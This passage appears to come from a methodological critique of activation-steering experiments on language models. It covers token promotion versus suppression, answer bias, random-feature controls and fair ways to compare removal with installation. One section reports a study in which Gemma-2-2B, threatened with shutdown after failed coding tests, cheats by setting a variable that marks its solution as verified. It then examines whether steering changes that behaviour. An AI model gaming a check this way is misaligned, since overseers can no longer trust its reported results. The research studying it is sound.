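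Feng and colleagues explain their result with earlier research suggesting that language models form predictions more by promoting likely tokens than by suppressing unlikely ones. This comparison can't test that explanation, though it may be true. The choice of units clearly matters, since Gemma2-9B averaged 78.2% without steering, 79.1% with randomly chosen units and 84.0% with selected ones across these three tests and two sets of maths problems.

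Some of the gains could also come from making the model favour a particular word. Steering one coordinate raised LLaMA2's accuracy on BoolQ to 74.5%. In the example given, this edit promoted "yes" and suppressed "no" on a question whose answer was yes. An edit that did the same on every question would raise accuracy if the model had been saying "no" too often. Measuring accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no would show whether this happened.

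### A direction that predicts cheating but does not stop it

*Emotion steering moves cheat* reports that steering with emotion directions changed a behaviour, but subtracting a direction that predicted the behaviour had no clear effect. The experiment was small, and the post carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong, citing a rule against text written with a language model's help. In the main scenario, Gemma-2-2B has failed a coding test seven times and will be shut down if it fails again. It can cheat by setting a variable that marks the solution as verified.

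The model cheated in 26% of unsteered responses. Adding a direction for calm and confidence raised this to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%. The next experiment used a probe trained to distinguish cheating from honest responses by their activations. Subtracting the probe's direction at every token lowered the cheating rate across three conditions by an average of 0 percentage points as scored by one judge model, and by 9 as scored by another. Most of the 9-point drop came from one condition, where the rate fell from 57% to 27%.

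These averages are evidence against a large, consistent effect, but each condition had only 30 to 50 responses and a margin of error of about 20 to 25 percentage points. The judges also disagreed badly. For the main scenario without any edit, one counted 80% of the responses as cheating and the other counted 33%.

Two kinds of subtraction reduced cheating, although the post describes the result as a difference between adding and subtracting. One steered away from calm and confidence. The other subtracted a direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, which lowered the rate from 65% to 20% in one scenario. These edits differed from the one that failed in how the researcher found the direction and in the layer they changed. The probe may have found a direction that accompanies cheating without helping to cause it. A test of subtraction itself would add and subtract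 the same direction at the same layer and strength, and do the same with random directions.

In a second scenario, where the model could copy a stored solution, steering either way along the emotion directions reduced cheating. The model cheated 46% of the time without steering, 8% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 0% when steered away from them. Similarly, clamping an SAE feature associated with cheating to either zero or a high value raised the cheating rate by about 25 points. When opposite edits have the same effect, they are more likely to be disrupting the model generally than controlling a particular behaviour.

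### Making the comparison fair

"Suppression" can mean removing something from a model's activations or making an answer disappear from its output. Clamping a refusal feature high prevents harmful answers by adding to the activations, while ablating a feature for one answer may let another appear. A comparison of success rates should state which kind of suppression it varies and which it measures.

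Suppression and injection also have to be judged by the same criterion, because checking that the old answer disappeared is a weaker test than checking that the right answer appeared. Experiments that switch a model between using a document and using its memory meet this condition, and so would a test that raises and lowers the frequency of a single behaviour with equally strong edits. In both cases, the experimenter should check the whole response, since a suppressed answer can return after the first few words.

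Comparison with matched random controls can change whether removal or installation looks more successful. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US capitals, the chosen features beat random ones by 9 percentage points at removing the old answer and by 27 at installing the new one. But random features alone removed 83.4% of the old answers, so the chosen features could improve on them by at most 17 points. The chosen features achieved more than half of the possible improvement in removal, against 28% in installation. Reporting the removal and installation rates for both sets of features is safer than relying on either the point difference or the share of possible improvement, because when random features remove most of the old answers, there is little room to see what the chosen ones add.
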